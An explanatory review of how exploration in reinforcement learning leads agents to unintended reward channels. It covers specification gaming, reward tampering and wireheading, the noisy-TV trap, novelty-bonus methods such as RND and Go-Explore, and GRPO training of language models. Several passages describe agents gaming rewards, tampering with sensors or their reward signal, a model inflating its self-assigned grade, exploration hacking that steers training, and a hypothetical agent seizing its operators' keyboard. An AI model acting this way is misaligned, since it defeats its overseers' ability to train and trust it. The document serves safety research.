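# Does exploration in reinforcement learning lead agents to discover and exploit unintended reward channels?

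## Exploration, reward and the ways reward can go wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical score, the reward, without being shown the right answers. The agent acts, the training code computes a reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to make the actions that came before a high reward more likely. Researchers have used this method to train game-playing programs and simulated robots, and more recently large language models that write code and solve math problems.

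An agent can learn only from rewards it has received, so it must sometimes explore by trying behaviour whose reward is unknown. Exploration can lead it to the reward the designers intended, or to one they never meant to offer, for example because the software has a bug or the scoring rule leaves something out. Whether exploration does lead agents to such unintended rewards, and whether they then keep exploiting them, is partly a theoretical question and partly an experimental one.

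### The learning loop

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a toy grid world containing one diamond, three rocks and a goal area in one corner. The agent moves one cell at a time and pushes a rock or diamond by walking into it. Its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks there.

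The state is the arrangement of the grid at one moment, and an action is a single move. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from the policy, and the return is the sum of its rewards. Many algorithms discount this sum so that later rewards count less. If a rollout lasts 20 steps and the diamond enters the goal area at step 8 and stays, the agent collects one point at each step from 8 to 20, for an undiscounted return of 13. If the agent also pushes a rock in at step 8, the rock's penalty cancels the diamond's reward and the return is 0.

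In each round of training, the agent runs its policy, the code records the states, actions and rewards, and the learning algorithm updates the policy to make actions from high-return rollouts more probable. The new policy visits somewhat different states, so the next round produces different data.

Once a policy earns some reward, the agent can exploit, repeating what currently looks best, or explore, trying something else to learn whether it is better. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) illustrates this choice with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where eating brings a certain reward of 21. A nearby bush has a one in ten chance of offering better food, and crawling there to look reduces the caterpillar's reward by 5. The trip is worth making if future reward is weighted heavily enough, since the caterpillar can stay on a good bush and permanently leave a bare one. If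 future reward has little weight, the best plan is to stay on the weed and never learn what the bush held. Even an ideal learner therefore leaves some possibilities untested, and these may include a loophole.

Commonly used algorithms do not weigh the value of information in this way. Designers compensate by making the agent's actions partly random or by using an intrinsic reward, a bonus that the learning algorithm gives for novelty or surprise. These methods are most needed when reward is sparse, meaning it arrives only after a long or unlikely sequence of actions.

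### Proxy reward and true reward

The training code computes the reward as diamonds minus rocks, which may or may not be what the designer wanted. Everitt and colleagues distinguish observed reward from intended reward. The more common terms are proxy reward, for the number the code computes, and true reward, for a measure of what the designer wanted. The agent trains only on the proxy reward. When researchers can compute the true reward, they use it as a separate check.

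A proxy reward can be incomplete and still do no harm. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth one point. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom never ranks two cleaning plans in the opposite order from their true values. A proxy that rewards only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although those two rooms are together worth twice as much. Inaccurate weights can also reverse a ranking. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 3 points but the proxy gives one point for each, cleaning the attic and bedroom scores 2 against the kitchen's 1, while the true values are 2.5 and 3. If the kitchen is truly worth only 2, the proxy no longer reverses the order.

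Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable when the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. This definition compares two reward functions and does not measure how bad the trained policy will be, a limitation that *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead examines the effect of optimization. A proxy may track the true reward well under an ordinary base policy, but optimizing the proxy may break that correlation and leave the true reward lower than before.

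Reward hacking usually means gaining proxy reward through a loophole without achieving the intended result. The loophole is a flaw in the task, the environment or the scoring rule, and an unintended reward channel is the way of gaining reward that the flaw makes possible.

### Four kinds of unintended channel

A bug in the environment can create an unintended reward channel. In *Back to Basics* (2018), a program learning to play the arcade game Q\*bert found a sequence of moves after which the game failed to advance to its second round. Instead, the platforms blinked and the score rose to nearly a million points; the researchers did not know why. The program used an evolution strategy, which tries random variations on a whole policy and moves towards those that score well. Although this method is only related to reinforcement learning, it also searches by trial and error on the score.

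In other cases the environment works as built, but the scoring rule leaves out part of the intended goal. The boat-racing game CoastRunners awards points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The agent caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

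The distinction between a bug and a scoring gap is not deep. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, trace both to assumptions the designer made, often without noticing. But the fixes differ, since the designer has to patch the game to remove a bug and rewrite the reward to close a scoring gap.

Tampering is interference with the reward signal. *AIXIjs* (2017), a browser demonstration of theoretical agents, includes a grid in which one tile lets the agent alter its own sensors. Every observation after that carries a reward of about 10 to the power 16, the largest whole number that the programming language handles safely and far more than the agent could earn by playing properly. Everitt and colleagues distinguish between changing the reward function, for instance by rewriting its code, and changing the information it takes as input.

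The fourth flaw is in the exploration bonus. Many bonuses reward surprise, measured by how badly the agent predicted what came next, on the theory that surprise indicates something still to learn. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) explains that this theory fails because prediction error does not distinguish uncertainty that shrinks with more data from noise that never does. Yuri Burda and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). They put a television into a nine-room maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. The agent could now generate endless surprise by changing channels, and its learning to reach the goal slowed drastically. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent with a novelty bonus had no influence over the noise but still spent roughly two to four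 times as long in the television's room as a comparison agent did. Lidayan and colleagues note that the opposite bonus, which rewards accurate prediction, can leave an agent sitting in front of a blank wall.

Of these, only tampering counts as wireheading. The term goes back to 1950s experiments in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres compulsively pressed a button and forgot to eat. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, treat wireheading as a subset of reward hacking. They argue that in ordinary reward hacking, the reward function measures what its designers built it to measure, but that measure doesn't fully capture what they intended. In wireheading, the agent interferes with how the reward is computed or observed. Their example is a language model whose reward is the grade it gives itself. On a summarization task,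 one such model's reward rose close to the maximum of 1 while its accuracy was near 0.05. Accuracy was about 0.20 when an outside measure set the reward.

The boat and the Q\*bert player do not tamper with the scoring system, so neither is wireheading. What Metoyer (2026) calls farming in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, such as repeatedly dropping and picking up a key because each pick-up is rewarded, is not wireheading either. The television comes closest. Metoyer compares it with a button that resets the agent's own reward signal, since both give the agent control over a source of intrinsic reward that does nothing for the task. But the bonus formula still measures prediction error correctly in front of a television, even though it is a poor guide to what is worth learning.

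Skalse and colleagues reasonably call the boundary between wireheading and a gap in the scoring rule "somewhat imprecise". If the state includes the sensors and the memory that holds the score, a reward function could penalize tampering with them, so failing to do so is another gap in the scoring rule. The term "wireheading" is still useful in practice because, as Africa and Ting observe, a scoring gap calls for a better reward, whereas wireheading calls for a design in which the agent has no control over its reward signal.

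### From a loophole to a habit

An unintended reward channel shapes an agent only if the agent reaches it, the learning algorithm reinforces what the agent did there, and the behaviour becomes stable. Evidence about one of these steps is often weak evidence about the others.

Exploration most directly affects whether an agent reaches a reward channel at all. In the maze of Burda and colleagues, before the television was added, an agent rewarded only for reaching the goal never reached it in any trial, so it had nothing to learn from. With a curiosity bonus added, agents typically learned to reach the goal every time. Likewise, an agent cannot learn to exploit a loophole that no rollout reaches, however large the reward. Krakovna and colleagues note that a strong algorithm may therefore find an intricate exploit in a slightly faulty task, where a weaker algorithm would have missed it and come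 closer to the intended solution.

Reinforcement depends on the proxy reward, not on anyone's intentions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, notes that a programming error in a reward function is, to the agent, "simply how the environment works", and that exploiting it is as valid as any other strategy. The effect of a lucky rollout on the policy depends on its reward relative to the alternatives and on how often such rollouts occur. Training does not necessarily end at the policy with the highest reward. Metoyer built a task in which solving the puzzle earned more reward than any failure could, with or without tampering, but found that agents with access to a tampering button mostly failed to learn the solution.

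Behaviour settles because the policy generates its own training data. The more often an agent takes the exploit, the less it samples anything else, and the fewer chances it has to find something better. Amodei and colleagues expected that an agent with an easy way to get high reward would not be inclined to stop. Metoyer cites experiments by Çağatan and Zhao in which language-model agents became locked into locally rewarding strategies before they had discovered safer ones. Adding a bonus for randomness did not help, because a small bonus had no effect and a large one disrupted training. Agents do not always stay with the exploit, though. Given long enough, some of Burda's agents left the television and reached the goal consistently. In the experiment where the agent could not influence the noise, it was still drawn to the television's room even after it had found the goal.

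Definitions of reward hacking apply at different points in this sequence. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, a reward can be hackable even if no agent has found a way to exploit it. Lidayan and colleagues use "reward hacking" only when an agent converges on behaviour that maximizes the total reward, including the bonus, at the expense of the real reward, so a temporary distraction would not count.

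### Reinforcement in language models

For language models, the state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and a rollout is a whole answer or attempt at a task. Exploration comes mainly from randomness in how the model samples tokens. Much of the recent evidence comes from models trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

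In GRPO, the current model writes a group of answers to each prompt (64 in the original experiments), and a reward model or an automatic checker scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from every score and divides by the group's spread. It then raises the probability of the tokens in above-average answers and lowers the probability of those in below-average ones. A cap limits how far a single update can move the model, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy. Older methods train a second network to estimate the expected reward, but GRPO uses the group's average instead. *Range-GRPO* (2026) builds on a variant that skips the division by the spread.

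The model therefore learns from differences in reward within the group. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that when all the answers succeed or all of them fail, the reward provides no learning signal. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which a model's rollouts are identical and it can learn nothing from the rewards.

If one answer in a group of failures passes the checker through a loophole, its reward is well above the group's average, and the algorithm reinforces it exactly as it would an honest solution. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the base rate, the share of rollouts that use the loophole before reinforcement learning starts. In *DeepSeekMath*, training made a 7-billion-parameter model's most frequent answer more accurate, but did not raise the chance that at least one of several samples would be right. The paper takes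 this to mean that training mostly promoted answers the model could already produce. If the same is true of loopholes, the exploits to worry about first are those the model can already produce.

### Finding by accident and seeking on purpose

In the cases so far, the agent didn't need to know that a loophole existed. The boat only had to enter the lagoon by chance and have its score recorded, which requires no concept of a scoring rule. Jang and colleagues remark that reward hacking need not be intentional, and Everitt and colleagues allow that even tampering might happen without advanced causal reasoning.

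An agent can also explore deliberately, to test an unintended reward channel it has already hypothesized. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter give a theoretical example in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent considers different hypotheses about where its reward comes from. One is that reward comes from satisfying the human operators, and another is that reward is whatever number someone enters at a particular keyboard. Both fit the agent's past observations equally well. An agent trying to maximize reward would gain from trying to seize the keyboard to see whether its reward increases.

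The difference affects how much protection rarity gives. Some versions of Super Mario contain a flaw that lets an exact sequence of moves make the console run arbitrary code. Random play would be very unlikely to produce that sequence, but people who understood the machine worked it out. Researchers cannot tell from a high score alone which kind of discovery led an agent to a loophole. They also need to know how often the behaviour occurred before training, or what the agent had represented about its reward. Exploration hacking is a separate phenomenon, in which a model strategically withholds or alters its exploration to influence the outcome of its own training.

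## How exploration methods find rare rewards

Suppose a task gives a reward only after 12 correct moves in a row, with four options at each move. An agent choosing at random gets the whole sequence right about once in 16.8 million attempts (4 to the power 12), and a thirteenth move would make that once in 67 million. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) explains that the time a random agent needs to reach its first reward grows exponentially with the number of exact moves required. Until then, the learning algorithm has nothing to reinforce. A loophole that takes 12 exact moves to reach is just as hard to find by chance, so a method that helps agents find rare intended rewards may also help them find unintended ones.

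### Random action in Montezuma's Revenge

The usual test of exploration is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps. The first reward is a key in the first room. To get it, the player has to climb down a ladder, cross by a rope, climb down a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. The player earns nothing on the way, and falling from a platform or touching the skull is fatal.

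DQN, an early deep-learning agent that did well on many Atari games, picks one of 18 joystick actions every four frames. It explores using the ε-greedy rule, acting at random with a small probability ε and otherwise taking the action it currently estimates to be best. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (Sasikumar, 2017) cites a DQN score of 0 on this game after 200 million frames. In *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017), another standard algorithm, A3C, also scored a consistent 0 after a similar amount of play, and the trained agent tended to die almost at once.

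Yet Salimans and Chen estimate that random play reaches the key about once every half a million steps. At one decision every four frames, a random player would get roughly a hundred keys in 200 million frames. DQN is far from random, since it mostly takes the action it estimates to be best. Still, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, doubt that exploration alone explains such failures, because later algorithms reached about 2,500 points without any special exploration method. Sasikumar's ε-greedy baseline, which used a different learning algorithm, learned to fetch the key reliably after about 20 million frames. It then rarely left the room, and when it did, lasers in the next room killed it. An agent has to find a rare reward often enough for the learning algorithm to retain the behavior that earns it, and the same applies to a rare loophole.

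Salimans and Chen avoided the problem by working backwards through a recorded human game. Their agent starts one jump away from the key. Once at least 20 percent of its attempts match the human's score from that point, the training code moves the start slightly earlier, and it repeats this until the agent starts from the beginning of the game. This replaces one long search with many short ones. In a toy task with two actions and N steps, random search needs on the order of 2^N steps, while the backward method needs on the order of N². For N = 20, that is about a million steps versus 400. But the method requires a demonstration and a simulator that can restore saved states.

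### Paying for novelty

Without a demonstration, designers can reward the agent for reaching states it has rarely visited. If N(x) is the number of times the agent has visited state x, a count-based bonus adds β/√N(x) to the reward, where β sets the bonus's size. The bonus for the hundredth visit is then a tenth of the bonus for the first. The formula uses a square root because statistical uncertainty about a state's value shrinks at that rate as visits accumulate.

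Plain counting breaks down in a video game because almost no screen ever recurs exactly. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They trained a model to estimate how probable each screen is, given the screens seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of a screen just before the model learns from it, and ρ′ the probability just after. If these came from real counts, N visits out of n in total, then ρ would equal N/n and ρ′ would equal (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving the two equations for N gives the pseudo-count:

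N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If seeing a screen once more raises the probability the model assigns it from 0.01 to 0.0198, the screen's pseudo-count is about 1. If the probability rises only to 0.0101, the pseudo-count is about 99, and the screen counts as familiar. Because the model predicts each pixel from its neighbours, a new screen made of familiar parts already has a fairly high pseudo-count. The bonus was 0.05/√(N + 0.01), where N is the pseudo-count, so it was 0.5 for something completely new (N = 0) and about 0.005 at N = 100.

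After 50 million frames of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with this bonus had seen 15 rooms, while the same agent without it had seen two. The agent with the bonus had an average score of 2,461, and one of its runs later reached 6,600 consistently. The learning algorithm also mattered. When Bellemare and colleagues removed a modification that helped the agent learn from distant rewards, the agent still explored far more than the one without a bonus, but its performance soon deteriorated.

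In the same work, Bellemare and colleagues sorted Atari games by how hard they are to explore. They judged that in eight of the easy games, including Kung-Fu Master and Seaquest, ε-greedy exploration finds a "score exploit", a way to maximize the score without achieving the game's stated objective. Agents don't need a novelty bonus to find the unintended reward in these games, because ordinary random play can reach it.

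Curiosity, the best-known alternative to counting, measures novelty by prediction error. A network f looks at the current screen x and the action a and predicts the next screen, or rather a compressed description of it, φ. The bonus is the squared distance between the prediction and what happened:

bonus = ‖f(x, a) − φ(next x)‖²

The agent's predictions are poor, and the bonus is high, where it has spent little time. The choice of φ matters a great deal. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. An agent that predicts raw pixels will never predict the leaves' movement correctly, so it stays curious about them even though they don't affect it. The paper proposes training φ on a different task, inferring which action the agent took from the screens before and after. This task doesn't require φ to represent the leaves.

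*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* tested this bonus without any game reward. The curious agent scored higher than a random one in about three quarters of 48 Atari games. The paper's explanation is that game designers place new sights along the path they want players to follow, and that dying sends the agent back to a start it already knows well. In games where points and novelty were largely unrelated, the curious agent could score lower than a random one. So curiosity finds intended rewards partly because designers put them where the new things are, and the bonus formula does not ensure that rewards and novelty appear together.

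### The noisy TV

A single pixel of noise can be enough to hold an agent that is rewarded for prediction error. Suppose the pixel turns black (0) or white (1) on a coin toss. The best possible prediction is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 every time, however long the agent watches. Meanwhile, the bonus for a corridor falls towards zero as the agent learns its layout. Eventually the pixel gives a larger bonus than anything still unexplored, which is why agents in the nine-room maze kept watching the television. Lidayan and colleagues call watching it a "reward-hacking policy", and the unintended reward channel here is the bonus itself.

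An agent rewarded for prediction error can also get stuck on randomness in a game's controls. Researchers often run Atari games with "sticky actions" to stop agents from memorizing a fixed sequence of moves. The emulator sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one it just chose, so an agent near the edge of a room in Montezuma's Revenge cannot know whether its next step will carry it across. Burda and colleagues found that an agent with a prediction-error bonus kept moving back and forth between two rooms, where its predictions kept failing. It averaged 400 points, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no exploration bonus. Similar behaviour appeared in two other games.

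Bonuses based on counts can fail in much the same way. Sasikumar's agent received a bonus for screens with rarely seen features. In the game Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the moving traffic kept producing such screens, even though it wasn't random noise. When β, which sets the size of the bonus, was 0.05, the agent left the chicken standing still and collected bonuses from the traffic, without ever receiving the reward for crossing. With β lowered to 0.035, it learned to cross.

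Designers have tried several ways to remove this unintended reward. Describing the screen only by what the agent can influence removes the reward from the leaves, but it fails once the agent holds the remote control, because the noise then depends on its own actions. Another approach, dating to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991, rewards the reduction in error after a learning step instead of the error itself, so a coin toss earns nothing on average. Burda and colleagues say such methods require a lot of computation and are hard to scale, and Bhaskara and Wang (2026) add in *Curiosity-Critic* that the one-step version relies on a single noisy sample.

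Burda and colleagues' own answer, random network distillation (RND), changes what the agent has to predict. One network, g, has random weights that never change. A second network, h, learns to reproduce g's output on the screens the agent sees. The bonus is the remaining mismatch:

bonus = ‖h(x) − g(x)‖²

The output of g is not random, since it is always the same for the same screen, so the error mainly reflects how little training h has had on similar screens. On Montezuma's Revenge, the method averaged 8,152 points, above the human average of 4,753, and its best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms. The method found no rewards in Pitfall!, where they are even sparser.

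After collecting all the reward it could reliably get, the RND agent often began behaving dangerously, such as by jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping in and out of laser gates. Burda and colleagues suspect that such moments stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. In their setup, the agent also counts novelty bonuses from later games, so that the risk of dying doesn't make it too cautious. If they had treated the game's points the same way, an agent could have collected an early reward, died on purpose and repeated this forever, so they counted points only up to the end of each game. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) later identified another problem, that RND's bonus is uneven across states at the start of training, before the agent has visited any of them.

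More recent methods still use prediction error but estimate how much of it is noise and subtract that part. In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict both the next screen and the variance of its own error. In small grid worlds with a television that the agent controlled, only their agent explored a significant part of the environment. Without the television, it did about as well as an agent using ordinary curiosity.

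Bhaskara and Wang train a separate network, the critic, to estimate the error that will remain once learning has finished, and subtract that estimate from the current prediction error. For the coin-toss pixel the estimate approaches 0.25, and the bonus falls to zero. They expect the critic to settle early, because judging how hard something is to predict is easier than predicting it. In a deliberately minimal grid world, their method learned faster and more accurately than prediction error, visit counts or RND. However, the critic cannot distinguish true randomness from a pattern that the agent's prediction network is unable to learn, so it steers the agent away from both. Bhaskara and Wang regard that as an efficient use of a limited network, but it could also make the agent miss something worth finding.

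### Remembering where to go back to

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, argue that novelty bonuses have a deeper weakness because the agent uses them up. For example, an agent that starts between two mazes might explore half of the west maze, wander by chance into the east one and finish it. The route back to the unexplored half of the west maze now earns almost no bonus, and the agent may have forgotten the way. Ecoffet and colleagues call this detachment. They describe a second problem, derailment, in which an agent remembers the way but may never get back because the random actions it takes to explore knock it off a long route that requires precise moves.

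Go-Explore deals with both by storing places in an archive. It shrinks each screen to 11 by 8 pixels with a few shades of grey, and treats screens that look the same at that size as one "cell". Each cell's entry holds a saved game state, the route that led there and the score so far. The algorithm then repeats a short loop:

1. Pick a cell from the archive, with a preference for promising ones such as those it has seldom visited.
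2. Restore the saved game state, without any exploration on the way.
3. Take random actions for up to 100 training frames, mostly repeating the previous action.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, and replace an old route when the new one scores higher, or scores the same in fewer steps.

This search phase uses no neural network. It produces a list of moves that works only if the game behaves identically every time. A second phase therefore adds randomness and applies Salimans and Chen's backward method to train a policy that can handle unexpected variation. The search solved the first level of Montezuma's Revenge in 57 percent of runs. The trained policies averaged 43,763 points, compared with 34,900 for human experts. The search also found a bug in the game, and Ecoffet and colleagues had to filter out routes that used it.

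*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) introduces Go-With-Uncertainty (GowU), which runs a population of copies of the game in parallel instead of keeping an archive of shrunken screens. Each copy makes short bursts of mostly repeated random actions. After each burst, the algorithm picks a winner, the surviving copy with the highest score. When rewards are sparse, scores are usually tied, and the tie goes to the copy whose current screen has the highest RND error. Copies that died restart from the winner's state, and every so often the whole group does. If all the copies die, each goes back to one of its own earlier states and continues from there. As with Go-Explore, the backward method then turns the best routes into a policy.

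Burda and colleagues reported the average scores in the table's first three rows, and Mhammedi and Cohan reported those in the last two.

| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exploration bonus | 2,497 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction-error curiosity | 400 | 0 | 1,712 |
| RND | 8,152 | −3 | 1,859 |
| Go-Explore, no game-specific knowledge | 43,791 | 6,945 | 2,281 |
| GowU, trained policy | 196,312 | 101,972 | 6,436 |

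The comparison isn't quite even, because only the last two methods can restore saved states during training. Most simulators allow this, but it is rarely possible in the physical world. GowU also solved four simulated robot tasks from camera images, with success rates of at least 95 percent. Three of those tasks involve a robotic hand, and for these the search phase included an extra point for touching the right object.

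When Mhammedi and Cohan removed the uncertainty signal from GowU, exploration failed, so random bursts and restarts alone are not enough. They acknowledge that RND can keep overrating noisy screens. But no policy in GowU trains on the uncertainty signal, which only decides where the search continues, so noise can waste some of the search without teaching the final agent to seek out noisy screens. The agent can still exploit the game's own score, and the search is now much better at finding ways to raise it. Mhammedi and Cohan had to add a rule to keep their algorithm away from a newly discovered bug in Montezuma's Revenge.

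### How language models explore

In the usual training setups, language models receive no novelty bonus, and their exploration depends on a few settings, including the sampling temperature, T. The model gives every possible next token a score z, and the probability of choosing that token is proportional to exp(z/T). Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the most likely token has a probability of 99 percent and the only alternative has 1 percent. At a temperature of 2 the alternative rises to about 9 percent, and at 0.5 it drops to about one in 10,000. A higher temperature affects every token, however, so it produces more mistakes as well as more new ideas.

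Sampling more rollouts per prompt makes a rare behaviour more likely to appear. A behaviour with base rate p appears in at least one of G rollouts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G. *DeepSeekMath* uses 64 rollouts per prompt. A behaviour with a base rate of one in a thousand would appear in about 6 percent of groups of 64 rollouts, and one with a base rate of one in a million would appear in about one group in 16,000.

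Designers can also add an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading probability across many tokens. Entropy is −Σ p log p, summed over the possible next tokens. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The bonus slows the drift towards a single answer, but it does not account for what the model has already tried, and it rewards a pointless variation as much as a new idea.

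This is crude exploration by the standards of Montezuma's Revenge, much closer to ε-greedy than to Go-Explore. It works because the model starts from a good guess. If each of 12 steps has a 90 percent chance of being right, the full sequence succeeds 28 percent of the time, compared with once in 16.8 million attempts for random choices. Similarly, a model that has learned from its training text how programmers cheat a test may need very little exploration to try that loophole.

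Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning then finds anything new or mostly makes existing answers more frequent. They usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that trained models did better with one try, but the original models overtook them when k was large. Training had made correct answers more reliable but narrowed the range of problems the models could solve at all. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) traces part of this to GRPO, which tends to reinforce correct answers that were already probable and neglect rare ones. Adding an extra reward for unlikely correct answers counteracted this tendency.

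Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *ProRL*. They trained a small model for much longer on a wide mix of tasks, periodically resetting the reference copy that limits its drift. The trained model beat the original across a range of values of k, and it solved some problems that the original never solved in their tests, however many samples it drew. These results are compatible if the length and variety of training matter as much as the algorithm. It is also unclear whether such solutions are new to the model, because a few hundred samples will almost certainly miss an answer that the original gives once in a million attempts, while a long training run may produce enough rollouts to find and reinforce it.

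## What theory says about complete and incomplete exploration

Better exploration methods let an agent reach more of its environment, including any loopholes. Theorists have asked what an agent would do if it explored until it had nothing left to learn. Under their assumptions, such an agent generally finds the unintended reward channel and keeps using it. The main counterargument is that no real agent explores so thoroughly, and an agent cannot learn to exploit a channel it never tries.

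### The delusion box

Much of this theory concerns AIXI, a mathematical agent that Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run it, but it is a useful model of an agent whose reasoning has no limits.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave agents of this type control over their own inputs. The task is in an inner environment, and everything the agent observes, including its reward, first passes through a "delusion box". Each action consists of a move in the inner environment and a program that the box applies to what the agent sees next. At first the box leaves everything unchanged, but the agent can program it to replace every reward with 1, the maximum.

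Whether the agent does this depends on P, its estimate of the probability that the box exists. If rewards are averaged over the agent's planning horizon, programming the box is worth at least P, because it earns the full reward whenever the box is really there. Let r be the average reward the agent expects from ordinary play in a world with a box. Ring and Orseau generously assume that in a world without one, ordinary play would earn the full reward of 1. Leaving the box alone is then worth at most P × r + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box by the time

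P > 1 / (2 − r)

If ordinary play earns 0.5 on average, the agent needs to be about 67 percent sure that the box exists, and if it earns 0.9, about 91 percent sure. A higher reward from ordinary play raises the certainty required, but an agent that is sure enough will still pursue the box.

Ring and Orseau assume in a footnote that the agent has already explored its environment and that P is high enough for their argument to hold. They show that a reward maximizer will use an unintended channel it knows about, but leave open whether it would ever discover one. The sensor-altering tile in AIXIjs is a small working version of their delusion box.

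Ring and Orseau also considered agents that maximize something other than reward. An agent whose goal is to make certain observations can program the box to display them. An agent that tries to predict its observations can make the box display something easy to predict. Similarly, a bonus for accurate prediction can lead an agent to stay in front of a blank wall. Only a knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, avoids constant use of the box, because the box would cut it off from the rest of the world. They argue this for a version that already knows its environment, and expect similar behavior from a version that has to learn about it.

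### Why visiting every state may not help

An agent might try to protect itself by learning which rewards to distrust. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied how well that could work. In their model, each state s has a true reward T(s) between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

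observed reward in s = C(s, T(s))

The observed reward and the true reward may be equal in most states, but in the lagoon of the boat-racing game, the observed reward is high and the true reward is 0. Everitt and colleagues also describe a house robot that discovers it can short-circuit its reward sensor by standing in the shower, which produces the maximum reading. They measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knew the environment from the start.

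They first proved a "no free lunch" theorem. If every true reward function and every kind of corruption is possible, then the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.6 when it bakes cakes. In one world, both readings are correct. In the mirror world, the true rewards are 0 and 0.4, but the sensor inverts them and gives the same readings. The robot has the same experiences in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. If it stands in the shower for 100 steps, it earns a true reward of 100 in the first world and 0 in the mirror world. Whatever it does in those 100 steps, the two totals add up to 100, so any gain in one world is an equal loss in the other.

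Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this is unsurprising, because unlimited corruption removes any connection between observed and true reward. They therefore made the problem much easier by assuming that the agent can reach any state from any other and can stay in any state, that states with a high true reward are common, and that only a few states are corrupt. They then considered two ideal agents. The first maximizes its observed reward. Some practical algorithms approach this behaviour in simple settings, including tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of how valuable each action seems in each state. The second treats observed reward only as evidence and maximizes its best estimate of the true reward.

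Even so, Everitt and colleagues constructed a set of worlds in which both agents do almost as badly as possible. If n states are at risk of corruption, the worst-case regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n in the long run. With ten such states, the agent loses 0.9 of a possible 1 at every step, even though at most two states are corrupt. This happens because the agent settles on one state after visiting them all. Whichever state it settles on, there is another world with exactly the same readings in which that state has the lowest true reward and an unpromising one has the highest. The agent stays in its chosen state because it cannot tell which world it is in.

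An agent can therefore explore everything and still settle in a state with a falsely high reward, such as the shower. It observes a state's reward only while in that state, where the corruption also occurs, so going back repeats the false reading. The result changes if the agent can check a state's reward from somewhere else, and several proposed remedies use this idea. The result also describes a worst case. Such environments exist, but Everitt and colleagues do not estimate how common they are.

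### Agents that must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, derived thorough exploration from asymptotic optimality, a guarantee that designers might want an agent to satisfy. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best possible from its current position. This requirement is modest in one respect, since an agent that has fallen into a trap can satisfy it by getting as much reward as the trap allows.

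The proof relies on Cohen and colleagues' No Heaven Assumption, that the real environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, an asymptotically optimal agent must try every computable plan infinitely often in any recognizable situation that keeps recurring.

To see why, suppose an agent pulls a lever five times and then never again, although it keeps walking past it. Now imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one, except that the sixth pull brings maximal reward forever. The agent's experience would be the same in both environments, so it wouldn't pull the lever a sixth time in the second one either. It would then forever get less reward than it could have, so it would not be asymptotically optimal there. The same reasoning applies to any finite number of pulls.

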